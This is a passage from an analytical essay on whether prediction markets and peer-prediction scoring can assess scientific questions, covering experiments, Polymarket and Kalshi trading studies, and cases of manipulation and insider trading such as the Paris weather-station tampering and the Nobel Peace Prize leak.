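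It also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This is a little too reassuring, because one person's discovery won't move a team's median unless that person convinces their teammates.

In the first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win only by lottery. The scores below are median errors in standard deviations, measured from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

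| Group | Best guesses | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Paying people to match superforecasters worked as well for best guesses as paying them for accuracy. It worked somewhat less well for the full range of forecasts (p = 0.03), but still clearly better than a lottery.

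Lehmann objects that the participants were trying to match people with much better records, whom the organisers scored against real outcomes, so this wasn't really a test of two equal groups predicting each other. On an unanswerable question, both teams would be trying to match each other's forecasts.

The second experiment came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Together they estimated that mandatory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save more than 40,000 lives that year.

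This agreement doesn't show that the rankings were right. The forecasters' median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. Later studies agreed with them that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do relatively little, but several found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The order they considered was stricter than most of those the studies covered. Astral Codex Ten notes that even a perfect match with the best scientific paper wouldn't be very impressive, because the forecasters might have read the paper and copied it. Two teams could also agree because both had copied the same paper.

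Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the differences were small on average.

The Forecasting Research Institute also used this kind of scoring in its 2022 tournament. People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. This could mean the risks are lower, but people with typical views may also find it easier to guess what others think.

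### Paying by the last trader's report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which later traders' knowledge stands in for the truth. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed chance. Everyone except the last few people then receives

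b × [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))],

where p is the forecast they found, q is the one they reported, r is the last person's forecast, and b sets the size of the stakes. This is Hanson's scoring rule with the last forecast in place of the outcome. If b is $100, someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains $16.70 if the last person says 80%, and loses $8.72 if the last person says 50%.

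A trader who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and reports 70%, should expect the last forecast to be 70% on average. Later evidence may move the forecast up or down, but a trader who could predict the direction would already have changed their estimate. Reporting 70% therefore gives the trader the best expected payment.

Someone near the end might do better by exaggerating, because the last person would treat the exaggeration as evidence and move their own forecast towards it. The market prevents this by closing at random and paying the last few people a flat fee. With a 2% chance of closing after each report, for example, about 50 people take part on average, and the last 10 might get the fee. Everyone whose payment depends on the last forecast is at least 10 people away from it, so the evidence later participants add should outweigh any exaggeration. If everyone repeats the opening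 forecast, nobody earns anything from the formula.

The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, start with the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. But scientists in one field mostly read the same papers. If 50 traders all trust the same flawed experiment, the last one will confirm the error and reward everyone who shared it. A market like this in 1920 would probably have paid geologists for calling continental drift impossible.

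*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the last trader "extremely powerful" and points out that a market anyone can join would be harder to protect. A person with many accounts could trade early with one and hope to trade last with another.

Experiments have tested only simpler designs, which settle on the closing price or on an average of the prices over time. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference between the two kinds of market. In another experiment, with 78 people, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

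The Many Labs 2 replications took so long that the organisers of a prediction market on them paid traders according to the final prices. No participant objected, but the traders had placed their bets expecting to be paid according to the replication results, so their acceptance shows only that they thought the solution was fair.

Osipov and Osipov worry that a final probability could also leave out some of what the traders know. In their example, a hypothesis and two alternatives start out equally likely. One expert has ruled out the first alternative and another has ruled out the second, so each gives the hypothesis 50%. Their combined evidence would prove it. But if each sees the other's estimate and assumes it is based on the same evidence, both will stay at 50%.

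Their solution adds a chat to a play-money market and picks the winning side at random, with probabilities set by the final price. A trader can buy first, then post the evidence and profit as the price rises, like the laboratory in Hanson's neutrino story. Readers would get the arguments as well as a number. The danger is that a persuasive mistake can earn as much as a proof if nobody spots it before the market closes.

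### Truth serums

Peer prediction methods reward people based on how their answers compare with other people's. In the simplest version, two referees earn money if they give a paper the same verdict. A referee who has spotted an obscure error may keep quiet about it, because the other referee probably missed it.

The economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, tries to fix this by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Suppose 40% of physicists say that a theory is true, although on average they predicted that 25% would. A "yes" then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and a "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. (Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions, and people also earn points for predicting accurately.)

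The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if they aren't the most common. It assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A physicist who believes the theory will then expect "yes" to be more popular than other physicists predict, and so expect to score best by saying "yes".

People can still coordinate on false answers that pay at least as well as honest ones. Lehmann describes an experiment with a basic form of peer prediction in which players quickly learned to do this, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. Cheating was easy in this experiment because people played the same simple game many times. Fixed pay also had an unusually good chance of working, because telling the truth took no effort.

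Most tests of the truth serum itself have a different flaw. The researchers didn't explain the scoring and just told people that honesty would earn them the most. People became more honest, but this shows only that the promise works. In one study of long-term energy prices, the serum gave high scores to experts who predicted that oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 51%, but a negative score to those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50%. No sensible measure of accuracy would score a middle range worse than the ranges on both sides of it. Lehmann concludes that the evidence doesn't yet justify using any of these methods in science, business or policy.

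### How scientists handle the same questions

Scientists usually get paid before their questions are settled. A climate researcher studying the year 2100, for example, draws a salary now. But, as Hanson complained, colleagues decide who does well and may reward popular views. Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets have the same problem, since they also pay people according to what their peers believe.

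Scientists have other checks on those beliefs. They can test a long-range model on past decades or on nearer predictions, and abandon it well before 2100 if it fails. They can study causes by randomly assigning people to a treatment. A geologist with new measurements can publish them and challenge a consensus, whereas a forecaster paid to match another team's forecasts gains nothing from evidence that the other team won't see.

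These checks are slow and don't always give a clear answer. Researchers could compare COVID-19 policies across 114 European regions only after governments had tried them, and studies still disagreed about stay-at-home orders. Karger's forecasters produced a ranking in two weeks, drawing on published epidemiological models, clinical papers and their own calculations. A minister who had to choose a policy in August 2020 could reasonably have used that ranking as a quick reading of the science so far and replaced it as better studies appeared.

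## Insider trading, manipulation and who makes prices accurate

Hanson's case for betting markets depends on money attracting people who know something and driving out people who don't. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can check whether this happens and who wins.

### An informed minority

*Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), by the four researchers who studied the company earnings contracts, covers all trading on Polymarket from 2023 to 2025, when 1.72 million accounts traded $13.76 billion. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes how Roberto Gomez-Cram and his colleagues tried to separate skill from luck. They simulated an account's trades 10,000 times, keeping the prices, sizes and times but randomly choosing, for each event, whether the account had bought or sold. They called an account a skilled winner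 if its real profit was in the top 5% of its simulated profits.

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of gains or losses |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners, and market makers who constantly offer to buy and sell | 3.2% | About 31% of gains |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | 69% of gains |
| Unlucky or unskilled losers | 67.8% | All losses |

If nobody had any skill, up to 5% of accounts would still pass this test, so the 3% figure alone is weak evidence of skill. A second test provides better evidence. The researchers randomly set aside some of the events, and 44% of the accounts that passed on the other events also passed on these. Since at most 5% of the unskilled accounts would pass again by luck, at least 41% of the accounts that passed the first time must have had skill. In published studies of mutual funds, only about 10% of managers classified as skilled keep that status. However,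 a random split doesn't show that skill lasts from one year to the next.

Skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. Gomez-Cram concludes that accuracy comes from "a small, highly informed minority", while the majority does most of the trading and pays for the minority's profits. Kalshi's political markets are even more lopsided. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports that the 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades made up 78.7% of the volume and earned a return of 1.5%, while people who traded only once lost 56% of their money. The heavy traders' bets showed no partisan pattern, which helps explain why prices can be reasonable even when many traders are partisan.

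These results support Hanson's claim that careless bettors lose to careful ones, but most of the gains went to accounts whose profits could have been due to luck. Wealth therefore moves slowly towards good forecasters, and a price weighted by wealth improves slowly too.

A bigger problem for scientific markets is that the informed minority makes its money from other traders' losses. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up 90% of Polymarket's volume in the study. Few people bet carelessly on whether a chemistry result will hold up, so a chemist has little to win from such a market unless a sponsor adds money. The informed traders' skills may not carry over to science either. Nechepurenko points out that the same label covers a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly and a trader with access to state secrets.

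### Real money and play money

Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has run prediction markets for 25 years, thinks real-money stakes matter much less than exchanges say. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes a bet he made with the economist Justin Wolfers in 2003. They compared Servan-Schreiber's play-money site, NewsFutures, with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, over more than 200 American football games. Both sites also competed against 1,947 individual forecasters. The play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth, so Wolfers lost the bet.

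The play-money and real-money markets finished two places apart in a field of almost 2,000, so play money worked about as well as real money for football. Servan-Schreiber's conclusion that money "did not matter at all" goes further than this result supports. According to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), another study found that real money improved accuracy for events outside sport.

He also compared Hypermind, his later play-money market, with the real-money exchanges PredictIt and Betfair on four political surprises of 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Donald Trump's election. Hypermind was the most accurate on all four, by an average of 16% over PredictIt and 17% over Betfair. If the three markets were equally good, one particular market would come first on all four about once in 81 tries. But Servan-Schreiber founded Hypermind and chose the examples, and four events are very few. (He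 also repeats the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence professionals by 30%, which the original comparison doesn't support.)

His explanation is more persuasive than his examples. In a play-money market everyone starts with the same amount, so traders can gain influence only by being right repeatedly. On a real exchange, people can bring in money they made elsewhere, and whether their extra influence makes prices more accurate depends on how they made that money.

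Hypermind pays $5,000 a year in prizes, so its users have some financial incentive. Small prizes and public rankings seem to be enough to get good forecasts from people who enjoy forecasting. Larger stakes mostly attract people who already know the answer and professionals who would not spend their working day on a hobby.

### Pushing the price

Someone with a stake in a forecast might lose money on purpose to change it. Hanson and the economists Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory market by paying some traders to distort the price. Prices remained as accurate as before because the other traders expected the distortion and adjusted the offers they would accept.

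The theory behind this result is that a manipulator's losses are someone else's profit. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a manipulator uses Hanson's market maker to push the price from 50 to 70 cents. The manipulator loses 0.087*b* on average, where *b* is the constant the sponsor chose, and whoever pushes the price back to 50 gains the same amount on average. *Crowds Believe in You* cites work showing that manipulators can make prices more accurate, because the easy profits attract informed traders.

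The same arithmetic shows why thin markets are vulnerable. If *b* is $10,000, correcting the price earns $872, which would pay for $500 worth of reading. If *b* is $1,000, correcting it earns only $87, too little to make checking the price worthwhile, and the manipulation also costs only $87. *Crowds Believe in You* describes a field test on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets that had fewer traders and less volume. Most markets on scientific questions would have few traders and little volume.

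### Changing the outcome

Other traders can't undo manipulation that changes the outcome instead of the price. In April 2026, Polymarket's contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris depended on a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that users twice won bets that month on unexpected temperature spikes. On 15 April, one trader bet $119 that the temperature would pass about 18°C and won $21,398, according to Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets*. The trader therefore paid about half a cent for each dollar of payout.

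Some of the evidence of tampering came from Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, which found that no other station in the Paris area had recorded the spike and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume.

Technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the sensor data and inspected the station. They found physical signs of possible tampering on one of the instruments, and the service filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. By 23 April the police were investigating. People guessed that somebody had used a lighter or a hair dryer, but Météo-France wouldn't say what it thought had happened.

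If someone did heat the sensor, their bet made the price a better forecast of how the contract would settle but a worse forecast of the weather. The exchange also gave them a reason to corrupt a scientific record that pilots and climatologists use. A contract based on the middle reading from three stations would be much harder to rig. If two stations read 16.9°C and 17.2°C and someone heats the third to 22°C, the middle reading is 17.2°C.

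### The Nobel Peace Prize

The five-member Norwegian Nobel Committee reportedly chose the winner of the 2025 Peace Prize on a Monday and planned to announce it that Friday. Bloomberg Government's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025) reports that bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado surged shortly after midnight on Friday, Norwegian time. The price of a Polymarket contract on her winning rose from about 3.75 cents to nearly 73 cents before the announcement, according to SlashGear's *2025 Nobel Prize Hit By Suspected Cyber Crime According To Norwegian Officials* (2025). Neither experts nor the media had mentioned her as a likely winner.

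Kristian Berg Harpviken, the director of the Norwegian Nobel Institute, opened an inquiry the same day. One of Norway's intelligence agencies helped investigate whether an insider had leaked the name or an outsider had stolen it. Harpviken later told Reuters, in an interview carried by Shepparton News, that the institute still didn't know who was responsible but mainly suspected a digital breach. He couldn't say whether the aim was to make money or to damage the prize.

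The leak raised the forecast for the eventual winner from 3.75% to 73%, which improved its Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, from 0.93 to 0.07 (lower is better). But the public gained only a few hours' notice of the result, while the institute had to investigate its own staff and improve its security. A committee that expects leaks may also write less down and argue less openly.

The benefit can be larger when an institution is hiding information people need. If a company withheld evidence that its drug was dangerous, an employee's bets could move the price months before the company published that evidence. But doctors would see only a falling price and wouldn't know whether side effects, a delay or a rumour had caused it. An employee who told the regulator would help them much more.

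### How much comes from insiders

Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to flag suspected insiders, because their skill test can't identify someone who bets once on secret information. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts that opened in the week before an event, bet at least $1,000 on that event alone, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. Their average profit was about $15,000, for a total of $29 million, or 0.2% of the volume. Some of the accounts probably belonged to newcomers who made one lucky bet on a big story.

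crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but in too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy. If that is right, exchanges could ban insiders without making most prices noticeably worse.

*From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, uses a broader screen and finds a larger total. It scores bets on size, timing, profit and how consistently they favoured one side. The screen flagged 210,718 trader-market pairs, with a win rate of 69.9% and about $143 million in suspicious profits over two years. The average profit per pair was only about $680, and selecting partly for profit inflates the win rate. Mitts and Ofir consider the total a lower bound because they left out small positions, sales and anyone who bet modestly to avoid attention. They also acknowledge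 that some of the patterns could be coincidence.

Their individual cases are harder to dismiss. In February 2026, one account placed its first bet on an American strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke. The price at the time of the bet implied a 17% chance, and the account made about $553,000.

Insiders can also discourage honest research. Suppose a contract is fairly priced at 50 cents, but 1 in 10 trades comes from someone who knows the answer, while everyone else buys or sells at random. After a purchase, the chance of a "yes" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. To break even, a dealer therefore has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 cents. A researcher who has worked out that the true chance is 53% can no longer profit from trading on that estimate.

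On Kalshi this effect seems modest. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) analyzed 41.6 million trades and found more informed trading in "single-name" markets than in broad ones, but the gap between buying and selling prices was only slightly wider in the single-name markets. Casual traders buy too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly settle "no", and their losses cover what dealers lose to insiders. A market on a single experiment would have plenty of potential insiders but few casual traders to cover those losses.

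### Betting on clinical trials

Kalshi began its pilot of drug-trial contracts in July 2026 with the data company AppliedXL. David Tsai, who runs clinical trials at a biotech company, started a petition against such bets. In Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (2026), he says a pharmacist who had bet on a cancer trial could change the infusion rate or the drug's temperature. Most trials hide which patients are getting the new drug, which would make a success hard to fake. But someone who weakened every infusion could hide a real benefit, so bets on failure are more dangerous.

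Leaks could do harm even if nobody tampered with anything. In *Clinical Trial Prediction Markets*, Windisch imagines a hospital where the first five patients in a trial all do badly by chance. A staff member bets against the drug, the odds fall, and patients elsewhere decide not to enrol. If half of all patients do badly anyway, a given hospital has a 1 in 32 chance of starting with five bad results, and a trial with 40 hospitals has a 72% chance of including at least one such hospital. Outsiders would see the price fall and assume it reflected the whole trial. Researchers restrict access to interim results to avoid this problem. A rival company could also bet against a trial to frighten patients away, and the trial might then fail for lack of participants.

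Kalshi spokesman Jack Such replies that investors can already profit from failed trials by betting against a company's shares, and that far more money is involved in the stock market. Windisch finds this only partly convincing, because stock markets usually check identities more strictly and a large company's share price depends on much besides one trial.

Some of Kalshi's rules address these worries. It lists a trial only after enrolment has closed, verifies traders' employment, and excludes trials whose patients are all children. Steptoe's *Prediction Markets Meet Pharma* adds that each contract settles on a public document chosen in advance, such as an approval letter, and that Kalshi bars trading by anyone with "material nonpublic information", meaning important facts that the public doesn't have. The enrolment rule deals with Windisch's main concern but does less about Tsai's, since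 patients may still be receiving the drug after enrolment closes.

### What the law allows

American law is looser than Kalshi's rules. Mitts and Ofir explain that the usual insider-trading laws cover securities, such as shares, but most event contracts probably aren't securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, has a rule against fraud, but people can still legally trade on information they obtained lawfully and without deception. In February 2026 the commission confirmed that it could apply the rule to prediction markets and announced its first fines, against a video editor and a political candidate.

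In April, prosecutors brought the first federal charges for insider trading on a prediction market. They accused an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, of making about $410,000 on Polymarket by trading on classified plans to capture the Venezuelan president. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that by October the Securities and Exchange Commission was also watching for insider trading, and that contracts on company earnings were raising new questions about oversight.

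Mitts and Ofir note that these rules bind Kalshi more tightly than Polymarket's blockchain exchange, so people with inside information have a reason to trade on Polymarket. They doubt that a bill to stop federal officials and congressional staff from betting on inside information would have prevented the cases they found, many of which involved soldiers, foreigners or company employees.

Kalshi's ban would also stop the neutrino lab in Hanson's story from trading on its unpublished result, which is how the lab earned back its costs. The law might allow those trades, since the lab produced the information itself. A rule that permitted bets on one's own findings but forbade bets on other people's secrets would be hard to apply, because a finding often belongs to several parties, including the university, the funder and, in medicine, the patients. Thicke's worry about secrecy would apply even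 to a lab that clearly owned its results.

### Which mistakes come to light sooner

Science has its own problems with incentives. Journals prefer positive findings, so many studies that find no effect are never published, which is called publication bias. Some researchers invent data. Nobody has to check for either problem by a set date. SCORE's main replication results came out 8 to 17 years after the papers it tested. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism.

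A prediction market contract settles by a known date, and anyone can then score the price. Suspicious trades were also noticed quickly in the best-known cases. The Nobel Institute started its inquiry within hours, Météo-France acted within about a week of the second spike, and prosecutors charged Van Dyke less than four months after his last trade. Public trading records help because outsiders can search them without permission, which they often can't do with a scientist's raw data.

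These are only the cases that somebody caught. Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech* cites an estimate that regulators uncover about 15% of insider trading in the United States. There is no similar figure for event contracts or scientific fraud, so we can't tell which system catches a larger share of its cheats. The evidence supports the narrower claim that markets expose bad forecasts on short-term questions much sooner than journals expose bad findings.

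Markets are worse at detecting false outcomes. In Paris, the exchange counted the bets as wins, and it took technicians and readings from other weather stations to show that something was wrong. Investigators also had to establish what Van Dyke knew, since a statistical screen can't distinguish a newcomer trading on stolen information from one who is lucky.

Markets have a version of publication bias. If a researcher spends a month on a question and concludes that the price of 70 cents is right, they have nothing to gain by trading. The price stays where it was, so other people can't tell whether an expert has checked it.
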